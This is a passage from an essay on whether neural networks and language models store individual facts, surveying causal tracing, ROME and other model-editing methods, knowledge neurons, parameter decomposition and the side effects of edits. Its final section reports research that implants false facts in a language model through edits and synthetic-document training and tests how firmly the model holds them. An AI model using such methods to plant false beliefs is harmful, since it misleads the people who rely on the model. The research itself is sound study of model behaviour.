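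Networks of different designs pose a harder problem. Network A's space has 73 dimensions. With a fifth hidden unit it would have 91, and the two spaces would have no points in common. "Dogs have fur" would then have a separate region in each space, linked by the fact that networks in either region give the right answer. The same problem arises if two networks have the same design but use different inputs to encode dogs and fur. Unless we can link the regions in some other way, all these networks share only a behavioural property.

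In *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?*, Stich and Ted Warfield replied to both Smolensky and Clark. Propositional modularity, the standard that Stich had helped set in 1990, also requires each belief to have its own causal role, and Smolensky had conceded that beliefs on his account do not have one. Clouseau's network would be in the regions for both the train belief and the hotel belief on every occasion, whichever one he relied on. Being in a region therefore cannot distinguish a belief in use from an idle one.

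### Corbí's answer and its inversion

Corbí argues that the variety of encodings rules out a mapping only if beliefs are strictly discrete. If beliefs depend on a background of other beliefs and skills, an encoding that varies with what else the network stores is not a sign of mismatch. People who believe that dogs have fur also have different backgrounds, and we count them as sharing the belief when their backgrounds are similar enough. He thinks we could likewise count network states as the same despite moderate differences, without looking for a property that all the networks share.

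This deals with the differences that come from other stored items, but not with those that come from random starting weights. Two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions have the same background in the relevant sense, yet they may still encode every proposition differently. Corbí's holism about belief has no counterpart to these differences, so a mapping would have to ignore them for some other reason.

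Corbí himself raises two further obstacles. We can describe a network's states far more precisely than a person's beliefs, so any mapping between them may be too coarse to explain much. There also seems to be no complete list of what a person believes, as there is of a network's weights, because which beliefs we attribute depends on what we are trying to explain. In response, he suggests mapping network states onto a new, technical kind of representation, less discrete than inner sentences and less vague than ordinary beliefs. He admits that this notion still needs to be worked out.

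He is more confident about general features. Networks and people both generalise spontaneously and tend to get gradually worse when damaged. Such a correspondence could hold for every network of a given kind, but it would not identify which state stores a particular proposition.

Corbí objects to inner sentences because they stay the same while beliefs shift, which inverts the argument of Ramsey and colleagues. Suppose a mapping pairs the sentences $F_1, \dots, F_n$ with the beliefs $M_1, \dots, M_n$. When the mind adds $F_{n+1}$, $F_1$ is unchanged but may now have to pair with a slightly different belief, $M'_1$. The old mapping is then no longer strictly valid, and the same happens with every change of belief.

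He expects the damage to be limited where the background is stable, so inner sentences might still roughly imitate belief in some areas, but a strict mapping would be unattainable.

A defender of inner sentences can reasonably reply that the new sentence, though it leaves the shape of $F_1$ unchanged, may well change what $F_1$ does. Once Clouseau learns that the morning train is out of service, for example, a stored sentence reporting that the butler claims to have come by train leads him to conclude that the butler is lying, which it did not do before. If content depends on such connections, the content of an unchanged sentence can shift along with the belief. One rule could then pair sentences with beliefs both before and after the addition, provided that it takes the whole store into account.

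The fact that encodings vary from network to network does not give sentences an advantage over networks. If a mapping must pair each item with a fixed state regardless of everything else, holism about belief rules out a strict mapping for both. If a rule for sentences may take the surroundings into account, a rule for networks may take the whole network into account, and variation between networks is not enough to exclude a mapping.

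### Conditions for a systematic mapping

Corbí treats the notion of a systematic correlation as primitive and does not define it. The cases above suggest what a mapping from propositions to network states would have to do:

1. It must be a rule, fixed in advance, that applies to networks and propositions not used in finding it. A list of past successes is not enough.
2. It may use facts about the whole network, but it must give corresponding results for networks that differ only in the order or scaling of their hidden units.
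3. It must distinguish networks that store the proposition from those that do not, including any that store its negation or have merely learned about dogs and about fur.
4. It must predict something beyond the answer to the question about $p$, such as which other answers would change if someone altered the state.
5. Its range must be explicit. That includes the designs, input codes and training to which it applies, and how often it may fail.

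A mapping that meets these conditions could still be approximate, and it might hold for only one family of networks. It also doesn't have to assign each proposition a separate place, just as the average kinetic energy of a gas has no location among its molecules.

The rule for erasing an item from a linear memory comes close to a mapping that carries over to other networks. It applies to any linear memory, given the item's input and the inputs of the other items, and the part it identifies varies between memories, as it should. It also predicts that subtracting this part will leave the memory's other answers unchanged, which can't be inferred from the current answers. But the rule gives a result even for an item the memory has never stored, and checking whether the item is there requires calculating the memory's answer. The rule also requires the input pattern that codes the item, so in a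 network that codes dogs and fur differently, someone would have to find the new pattern before applying the rule.

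## Finding where a language model stores a fact

To erase a fact from a language model with the rule for linear memories, a researcher first has to find which weight matrix acts as the memory for that fact and what input pattern the matrix receives when the model recalls it. The first influential attempts, in 2021 and 2022, used models that are small by today's standards. They are now mostly of historical interest, but later work developed in response to their problems.

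### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Suppose the fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The researcher gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" under three conditions:

1. In the clean run, the researcher notes the probability of "Paris" and saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Eiffel Tower". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Paris" drops.
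3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the activations at one position and one layer with their saved values. The rest of the computation continues as usual.

The researcher repeats the third run for each position and layer, and measures how much of the answer comes back:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

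Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in the example) after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

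Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs used the restored information. They restored the clean state at a low layer but held the MLPs above it at their corrupted values. Restoring low layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. They did not see this pattern when they held attention at its corrupted values instead. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's memorised properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

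Tracing locates something less specific than a proposition. GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Tower" are the same whether the prompt continues with "is in" or "was completed in". Tracing therefore finds at most a bundle of the subject's attributes at that position.

### The ROME edit

Activations do not show which weights produced them, so Meng and colleagues also changed the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one middle-layer MLP as a linear memory and applies the rank-one update to it. Changing the model's output to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome requires a key and a new value.

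The key is the pattern of hidden activations in that MLP at the last token of the subject, averaged over short random texts that end with "The Eiffel Tower". The value is an MLP output that makes the model answer "Rome", found by an optimiser that also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a". The penalty matters because the key identifies only the tower, not the question about its city, so the new value also affects the model's other answers about the tower.

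Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements, each meant to replace a true one. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also checked similar subjects for which the old answer was still correct, such as other buildings in Paris.

| Change to GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | New answer preferred for paraphrases | Old answer still preferred for similar subjects |
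|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Further training of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

Further training either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed to extend it to paraphrases, while ROME largely avoided both problems. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

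### Wording, direction and choosing the fact in advance

Chalmers regards causal tracing as a genuine attempt to find propositions in a network, but he lists several limits, including that the results depend on direction. After an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "The Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues likewise found that changing a model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing both requires two edits.

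The results also depend on wording. Chalmers reports that edited models handle "cheese" and its French equivalent "fromage" quite separately. A sentence and its translation express the same proposition, so a state that works for only one of them encodes something narrower, closer to a link from one string of words to another.

Tracing also requires the researcher to choose the fact, write a prompt for it and know which answer to look for, so it can't produce a list of what a model stores. It applies only to belief-like states, although Chalmers suggests that researchers might extend it to goals or probabilities.

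### Knowledge neurons

A year before ROME, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in individual hidden units of MLPs, which they called neurons. They gave BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The version they studied has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons.

The method scores each neuron by raising its activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and adding up the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer. The score therefore equals the drop in probability from switching the neuron off. The method then keeps the high-scoring neurons that recur across several phrasings of the same fact, to filter out those that respond to grammar or particular words.

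This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, largely because Dai and colleagues adjusted how often a neuron had to recur to be kept. They did this for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average was between two and five.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect, so the method did find neurons that affect the answer. But zeroing a fact's neurons left most of the probability intact, so other parts of BERT must also have supported the answer.

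The neurons were partly specific to a relation. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. When Dai and colleagues zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for "place of birth", BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by 107% on facts with that relation and by 1% on others. The results for single facts were weaker. Changing the output weights of a fact's neurons made the new answer BERT's top choice in 34.4% of cases. In Meng and colleagues' test on GPT-2 XL, the method led the model to prefer the new answer 29% of the time, compared with 22% without an edit.

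Most of the neurons were in the top layers of BERT, whereas the effect found by tracing was in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues examined only the blank, where the model produces the answer, while the middle-layer effect in tracing occurred at the subject.

Later work extended the search to models that process images as well as text. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) scored sets of neurons on how much of the target knowledge was lost when they were suppressed and how much other knowledge remained. Suppressing the neurons chosen by an earlier method left the most other knowledge intact but removed less of the target knowledge, which suggests that those neurons had little to do with any particular knowledge.

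### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing using averages over many facts, while Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answers correctly, traced each one through the MLP layers, and then edited it separately at each of nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and editing works best at that place, a stronger trace at a layer should predict a more successful edit there.

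Facts with stronger traces at a layer were generally not easier to edit there. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, they were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change, but edits within that range still worked.

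These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME raised the probability of the new answer by at least 96% of the possible amount, on average, at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

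Editing one layer can change a model's answer even if the fact is stored mostly in other layers, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose three layers contribute 1, 3 and 2 points to the score for "Paris", and nothing to the score for "Rome". If an editor changes the first layer so that it also adds 9 points to "Rome", the model answers "Rome" by 9 to 6. The second and third layers still add 5 points for "Paris", so the edit has changed the answer without removing the old fact. An edit to an early layer can also change what later layers receive, so that they no longer add their points for "Paris".

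Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. They find this puzzling because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage. But Meng and colleagues had cited a study that found that exchanging layers changes little.

A successful edit therefore shows that a set of weights can hold a fact, but not that those weights held the original fact. Hase and colleagues think tracing still shows where activations carry information about a fact, but that this is a different question from where to intervene to change the model's answer.

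A fact may also have no single location. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms of different kinds, whose contributions add up to favour the right answer.

### The neurons behind Michael Jordan

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out neuron by neuron how a model looks up a fact. They asked a language model with 2.8 billion parameters which of three sports various athletes play, and narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers, 2 to 6. These layers receive the first name and surname as a sum of two patterns and produce a representation of the sport, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

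The task is harder than it looks, because the layers have to respond to the combination of first and last name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that doesn't mean a Michael Duncan did. A linear system can't give high scores to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and low scores to Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the scores for the first pair must add up to the same total as the scores for the second.

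Two experiments contradicted the simplest hypothesis, that each neuron detects a particular set of full names and adds everything the model stores about those people. Under that hypothesis, the five layers would work side by side, but performance dropped when the team cut the connections between them. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about one person. The team tested this by removing neurons one at a time and measuring the effect on nine facts the model could recall about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the years of his NBA draft and an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both are years.

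The other hypothesis was that the early layers give each name its own pattern, regardless of who the person is, and the later layers look that pattern up. If so, the athlete's sport should be undetectable until the lookup begins. But a simple classifier could already identify the sport for about half the athletes from the names alone, compared with a third by chance, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A larger rise between layers 4 and 5 suggested that layer 5 does some specialised lookup.

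One neuron in layer 5 was more active for baseball players, and removing it raised the model's prediction error on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the heading "External Links". If it represented anything, it was an attribute shared by many athletes, not a fact about any one of them.

The team thought it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. It could isolate a circuit for one relation, athlete to sport, but could not split that circuit into entries for individual athletes. Still, the Michael Jordan result is evidence that the model does not store everything about a person as one indivisible bundle. Tracing could not have shown this, because it restores the whole state at the subject at once. The result is not decisive, because removing neurons one at a time can miss neurons that compensate for one another.

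### Splitting the weights into components

Two years later, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. Part of the difficulty is that a neuron is a poor unit of analysis. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) explains that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context, so researchers can't simply read off what its weights do.

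Parameter decomposition looks for better units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are mostly unnecessary for any one input. Later versions write each weight matrix as a sum of outer products:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each component $c$ responds to one direction in its input, $V_c$, and writes to one direction in its output, $U_c$. A linear memory has the same form, but here the researcher starts with the trained weights, without a list of keys and values.

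In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained such components for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A second network estimates which components each input needs. The procedure then removes the others, wholly or partly, in the combination that changes the output most, and adjusts the components until even this leaves the output almost unchanged. The test defines precisely what it means for part of a network's weights to be idle on a particular occasion. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had thought this impossible for the beliefs of Network A.

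The result was about 10,000 components, of which the model needs only a small fraction for any one input. Those that Bushnaq and colleagues examined in detail are mechanisms, mostly for grammar and punctuation, and none is a proposition. One pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is", and other groups help the model choose between "his" and "her" or close a bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand a part of the model that predicts emotions.

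It is also unclear how much the components reflect the network and how much they reflect the method. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested an earlier version of the method on toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. If the penalty for using many components was too weak, several components handled the same input feature, and if it was too strong, the method split a single mechanism into too many pieces. Nobody knows in advance how many components a language model should have. Repeating the full decomposition of the four-layer model from a different random start gave components whose best matches across the two runs had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

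*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) addresses this by tying each component to features that the model's activations represent, which rules out many of the alternatives. They applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model, and recovered a known mechanism that completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each unit the method finds is again a mechanism, in this case a link between features. A component that reads a feature for the Eiffel Tower and writes one for Paris would be closer to a fact, but it would still need something to mark the relation as location.

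In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call parameter decomposition more or less ready for "models people care about", but the method has not yet produced an inventory of the facts stored in any model.

### Erasing a memorised completion

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) have probably come closest to isolating a single item this way. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, they decompose only the weights that process a few chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large component. They targeted two very common lines of Python, "import numpy as", which continues with "np", and "import pandas as", which continues with "pd".

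The study found 248 components in a 12-layer model. Some affected only the first line, some only the second, and some both. Many of the shared components, such as those that respond to the start of any line, also worked on ordinary text. This sorting separates memorised material from more general processing, at least for these two lines. Removing the components specific to one line stopped the model from completing that line and barely changed its predictions on other text.

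Vigouroux and Sharkey needed the general text to get this result. When they ran the decomposition on the two lines alone, the components reproduced both completions, but removing any of them damaged other predictions. As in a linear memory, finding a change that leaves other predictions intact requires taking the other inputs into account.

They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, but not the input directions. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in realistic code. This is stronger evidence than an edit that adds a new answer, because it redirects connections the model already used. It still doesn't prove that the facts were stored in those components. One of the two pairs is in an attention layer, where it copies information from the library's name to the next position, so it may pass information along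 rather than store the fact.

The unit is a link between two strings of text. A programmer who writes "np" knows it is the usual abbreviation for numpy, but a model could complete the line without being able to answer questions about the abbreviation. Vigouroux and Sharkey call their example a relatively easy target and expect facts about the world to be harder to remove. They also warn that if a model stores something in several redundant ways, the decomposition may find only some of them.

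### Choosing the location during training

A trainer can avoid the search by deciding in advance which weights an example may change. In Network A, the natural choice for the proposition about fish and eggs would be the eight weights that none of the other sixteen propositions uses.

The same approach for a language model would reserve some weights for chosen texts and block those texts from changing the rest. The trainer has to label the texts, and labelling everything about a topic is much easier than labelling every passage that implies one proposition. If an unlabelled text also mentions that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, training can store that fact in the other weights too. The method would also show only where the trainer put a fact, not where ordinary training would have stored it.

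## What else changes when one fact is added or altered

A network that trains only on new facts can lose the old ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network sums that involve adding 1, such as 4 + 1, and then trained it only on sums that involve adding 2. The network learned the new sums easily, but after one round of this training it could no longer answer the old ones reliably. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first.

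Researchers call this effect catastrophic interference. Both sets of sums use the same weights, and nothing in the second stage of training corrects new errors on the first set. A network can usually learn both sets if the trainer mixes them, so the weights can store both and the damage comes from the order of training. Later experiments change only a single fact, using methods designed to leave everything else unchanged.

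### One edit in three rings of facts

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 numbered entities. The entities are arranged in three rings, each containing all of them in its own random order. Each fact gives the entity one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of the rings. That makes 24 relations and about 49,000 facts. The training text consisted of random walks, in which each entity is followed by a relation and then by the entity that relation leads to.

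The trained model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that chained two relations in a combination it had not seen. When Nishi and colleagues plotted its internal representations of the entities, the points lay in rings. The model had therefore learned how the entities were arranged as well as the individual facts.

They then changed one fact at a time with ROME, the rank-one editing method, and measured how far the representations moved:

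$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

Each $D$ is a table of the distances between the representations of every pair of entities, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $R$ is 0 if no distance changes and 1 if every distance doubles.

Some edits gave an entity a false neighbour, one to four steps from the true one. The table shows the average effect on a ring that the edit did not involve and whose facts the editing method was set to protect.

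| Steps between old and new answer | Change in recall, percentage points | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Even when Nishi and colleagues corrected a fact that the model had learned wrongly, recall fell by about 22 points on average in all three rings. Across the edited models, greater distortion went with a greater loss of accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). $R$ is a rough measure of distortion, because it also rises when all the distances grow by the same factor and the ring keeps its shape. This may be why a one-step edit gave an $R$ of 1.8 although the model lost few facts.

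This is probably because the model uses an entity's position in the ring for many facts at once. An edit that assigns a slightly wrong neighbour requires only a small shift in position, but one that assigns a distant neighbour requires a position that conflicts with the rest of the arrangement. Nishi and colleagues found the same link between distance and distortion with three other editing methods. So none of the four methods could isolate a fact in this model, although some other change to the weights might.

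They also looked for the effect in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, whose representations of the months form a ring. They made 36 edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", replacing September with August, July or June. The further the new month was from the correct one, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The experiment used dozens of edits, so it does not show that one edit would have done comparable damage.

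### Two kinds of spread

Changing one fact should change some others. If an edit makes a network place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the network should also stop placing it in France if its beliefs are to be coherent. The common-sense idea of belief allows for this, as in the case of Henry and the unplugged phone. Changes in unrelated facts are evidence against functional discreteness, because they mean that the change to one belief was also a change to others. The losses in the other two rings were of this kind, since the order of one ring implies nothing about the order of another.

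To score an edit, a tester has to decide which other statements the model should now judge differently. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an edit makes a model accept that a viper is a vertebrate.

| What the test measures | Statement | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A viper is a vertebrate | The model accepts it |
| Paraphrase | Vipers are vertebrates | The model accepts it |
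| Entailed fact | A viper has a brain | The model accepts it |
| Similar but neutral fact | A viper is venomous | The answer stays the same |
| Random fact | Chile is a country | The answer stays the same |

Three years later, Hase and a different group of co-authors questioned whether anyone can draw these lines reliably, in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024). They point out that learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's confidence that it is venomous, though it is hard to say by how much. The statement about venom in the table is therefore not strictly neutral.

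They give several other reasons why the right set of changes is hard to define. An edit may be compatible with many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both something else, and the edit doesn't specify which. The conclusions a believer should draw also depend on its background beliefs, so two models could reasonably respond to the same edit in different ways. Editing data sets usually contain only a statement, such as "The Space Needle is in London", without a source or supporting evidence. And if the Moon were made of cheese, nobody could list all the consequences for the history of the solar system.

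They instead used an artificial setting with a definite standard. They trained a transformer on generated sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model calculates exactly how probabilities should change with new evidence. After edits, the transformer's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones.

The random facts are the most useful for testing functional discreteness, because under almost any standard of rational belief, the status of Chile does not depend on vipers. The harder cases matter more for judging whether a model is coherent.

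### Facts that follow from an edit

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, is the usual test of whether an edit also changes the facts it implies. Some of its questions test what follows logically from the edited relation. If an edit makes Tom the brother of Anna, Anna should become Tom's sister. Others combine the edit with a second fact, so after an edit that moves a tower to Rome, the model should place it in Italy. The benchmark also checks facts that should stay the same, such as Anna's other brothers and her place of birth.

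*SUIT* (2025) reports results on 100 edits about well-known entities for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and its own method, SUIT. MEMIT is the batch version of ROME. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions orthogonal to the keys of protected facts, much like the clean erasure of an item from a linear memory.

| Type of question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical by-product of the relation | 19% | 21% | 26% |
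| Edit combined with a fact about the new answer | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Subject described through another entity | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another name for the subject | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Other correct answers preserved | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject preserved | 22% | 60% | 50% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT were perfect on alternative names but failed on about three-quarters of the logical consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025) also calls logical generalisation the hardest category. It uses logical rules to work out the consequences of an edit, then edits those too. The need for these extra edits suggests that the model does not derive the consequences from the edited fact when asked.

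More recent scores are somewhat higher but rest on very few cases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests two models that fill in missing words in any order, and reports scores on logical by-products of 33% from nine edits for one and 50% from eight for the other. It also warns that the benchmark counts only edits that pass an initial check. Between 18 and 99 edits contributed to the various scores, so a method may look better because only its easier edits counted. *PropMEND* (2025) also notes that a model can answer some of the benchmark's questions by copying from the edited fact.

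Poor results on implied facts do not count against functional discreteness. If an edit changes a fact but not its obvious consequences, the fact has changed more independently than it would in a coherent believer. A model could do badly on RippleEdits because it stores "Tom is Anna's brother" and "Anna is Tom's sister" as two separate items.

### Changes in facts that do not follow

Edits caused severe unwanted changes in the small models that Hase and colleagues studied in 2021, which had about 100 million parameters. One data set paired logically unrelated questions about the same person, such as which award a scientist received and where she studied. After one edit, at most 48% of the answers that should have been unaffected stayed the same. After ten successive edits, only about 7% did. Most of the answers that changed had already been wrong. On another data set, single edits left 96%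 of correct answers unchanged, compared with 75% of incorrect ones. This suggests that well-learned facts were more stable than guesses.

Hase and colleagues also mapped the dependencies between claims by reversing a model's verdict on each of 10,444 claims in turn and recording which other verdicts changed. A single reversal changed about 180 others on average, or 1.7% of the total. For a model trained on a different set of 8,642 claims, the average was about 1,120, or 13%. They could see no reason why particular claims were connected and described the pattern as essentially random. These models fell well short of functional discreteness when changed by this training method, which did nothing special to protect other facts.

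In larger models, changing one fact tends to affect others that the model represents similarly. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same entity from effects on facts that look unrelated but have similar internal representations. It predicts the second kind by measuring how closely those facts' representations align with that of the changed fact. A linear memory with overlapping inputs would show the same pattern.

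Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far side effects spread when a method removes a whole subject. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then asked roughly 350,000 questions on topics at different distances from the target. Accuracy fell more on topics close to the target than on distant ones. The pattern depended on the removal method but was nearly identical on three other models. They conclude that the side effects are a property of the method and not of the model. Alternatively, the four models may organise these topics similarly, so that each method affects the same neighbouring topics in all of them. In either case, the damage from one method does not directly measure how entangled the stored facts are.

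After an edit, a low score on questions meant to detect damage to other facts may have little to do with the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on such questions. Under one scoring rule, the model scored 35.7% on about half of them and 0% on the rest, while under another it scored 97.6% and 81.2%.

Tests of model editing have overstated its success. Many studies used "teacher forcing", which supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while testing the later ones. If the right answer is "Lake Geneva" and the model starts with "Mount", the test still supplies "Lake" before checking the second word. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that letting models write their own answers lowered the scores of every editing method, especially the weaker ones.

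### Thousands of edits in a row

Maintaining a model by editing means changing many facts over time, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes two ways this can fail. New edits may damage earlier ones, as in catastrophic interference, or the accumulated changes may move the model so far from its original state that its general abilities collapse. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that studies of repeated editing now usually test for both. They score the model's general abilities as well as whether edits succeed, hold up under paraphrase and leave unrelated facts unchanged.

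Methods that do well on single edits can fail completely. *MEMOIR* (2025) gives these results for a Llama 3 model after 7,000 edits in sequence:

| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| WISE | 59% | 57% | 100% |
| GRACE | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 92% | 85% | 99% |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the model's original weights. The other three put the new facts in an added memory, so their success is little evidence of how separately the original weights store facts. GRACE comes closest to a local scheme. It stores each edit as a separate entry, which takes effect only when a question is similar enough. It retains every edit and leaves everything else intact, but an edit usually fails to take effect when the question is paraphrased. Hinton and colleagues had identified the same drawback of local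 storage.

By 2026, some methods could also change a model's original weights thousands of times without causing it to collapse. According to *HiEdit* (2026), most earlier methods sharply reduce general abilities after 5,000 edits. A model edited with HiEdit scored close to the unedited model on most general tests after 10,000 edits, and its scores remained strong after 20,000. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that its method preserved language, mathematics and coding abilities better than AlphaEdit over 10,000 edits.

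*More Edits, More Stable* traces one source of stability to a step that rescales each update using statistics from earlier edits. This step makes successive updates nearly orthogonal and limits their size, so they interfere less, and early edits even make later ones easier. Without it, performance collapses immediately. Much of the earlier damage therefore came from the editing methods and was not an unavoidable result of sharing weights.

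### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

An edited model may repeat a new fact without using it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether implanted facts behave like those a model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods:

- For prompting, they wrote 20 sets of instructions arguing for each false fact and used the most convincing one.
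- For mechanistic editing, they broke a detailed description of the fact into single sentences and edited each one with AlphaEdit.
- For synthetic-document training, they trained the model further on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Some of the false facts were plausible events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to a rival league in 2022. Less plausible ones contradicted specialist knowledge, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

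The first tests measured how widely a fact generalised. For example, after implanting the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents generally used the new temperature, except when the implanted fact was absurd. Mechanistically edited models mostly did not. AlphaEdit works best on short statements with a clear subject and object, so part of its failure may come from using it to implant a complicated story. Adding more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help.

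In the second set of tests, Slocum and colleagues challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text containing the implanted fact, or having another model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted and mechanistically edited models often stopped asserting the fact, while those trained on documents usually defended it. Longer reasoning made little difference. With up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, a second model trained on documents changed its position in at most 10% of cases.

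The third set used probes, simple classifiers trained on activations to separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained on ordinary facts classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false, whether the model had been prompted or trained on documents. Yet it was the prompted beliefs that often collapsed when challenged, so passing this probe does not show that a belief is firm.

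A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. The researchers trained probes on all but one of the facts, including some that the model already knew, and tested them on the one left out. The probes could still distinguish most of the false facts from true ones. After document training, they failed on every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about events shortly before, but on no others. A difference in representation need not mean that the model disbelieves the false facts, since the documents use more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does.

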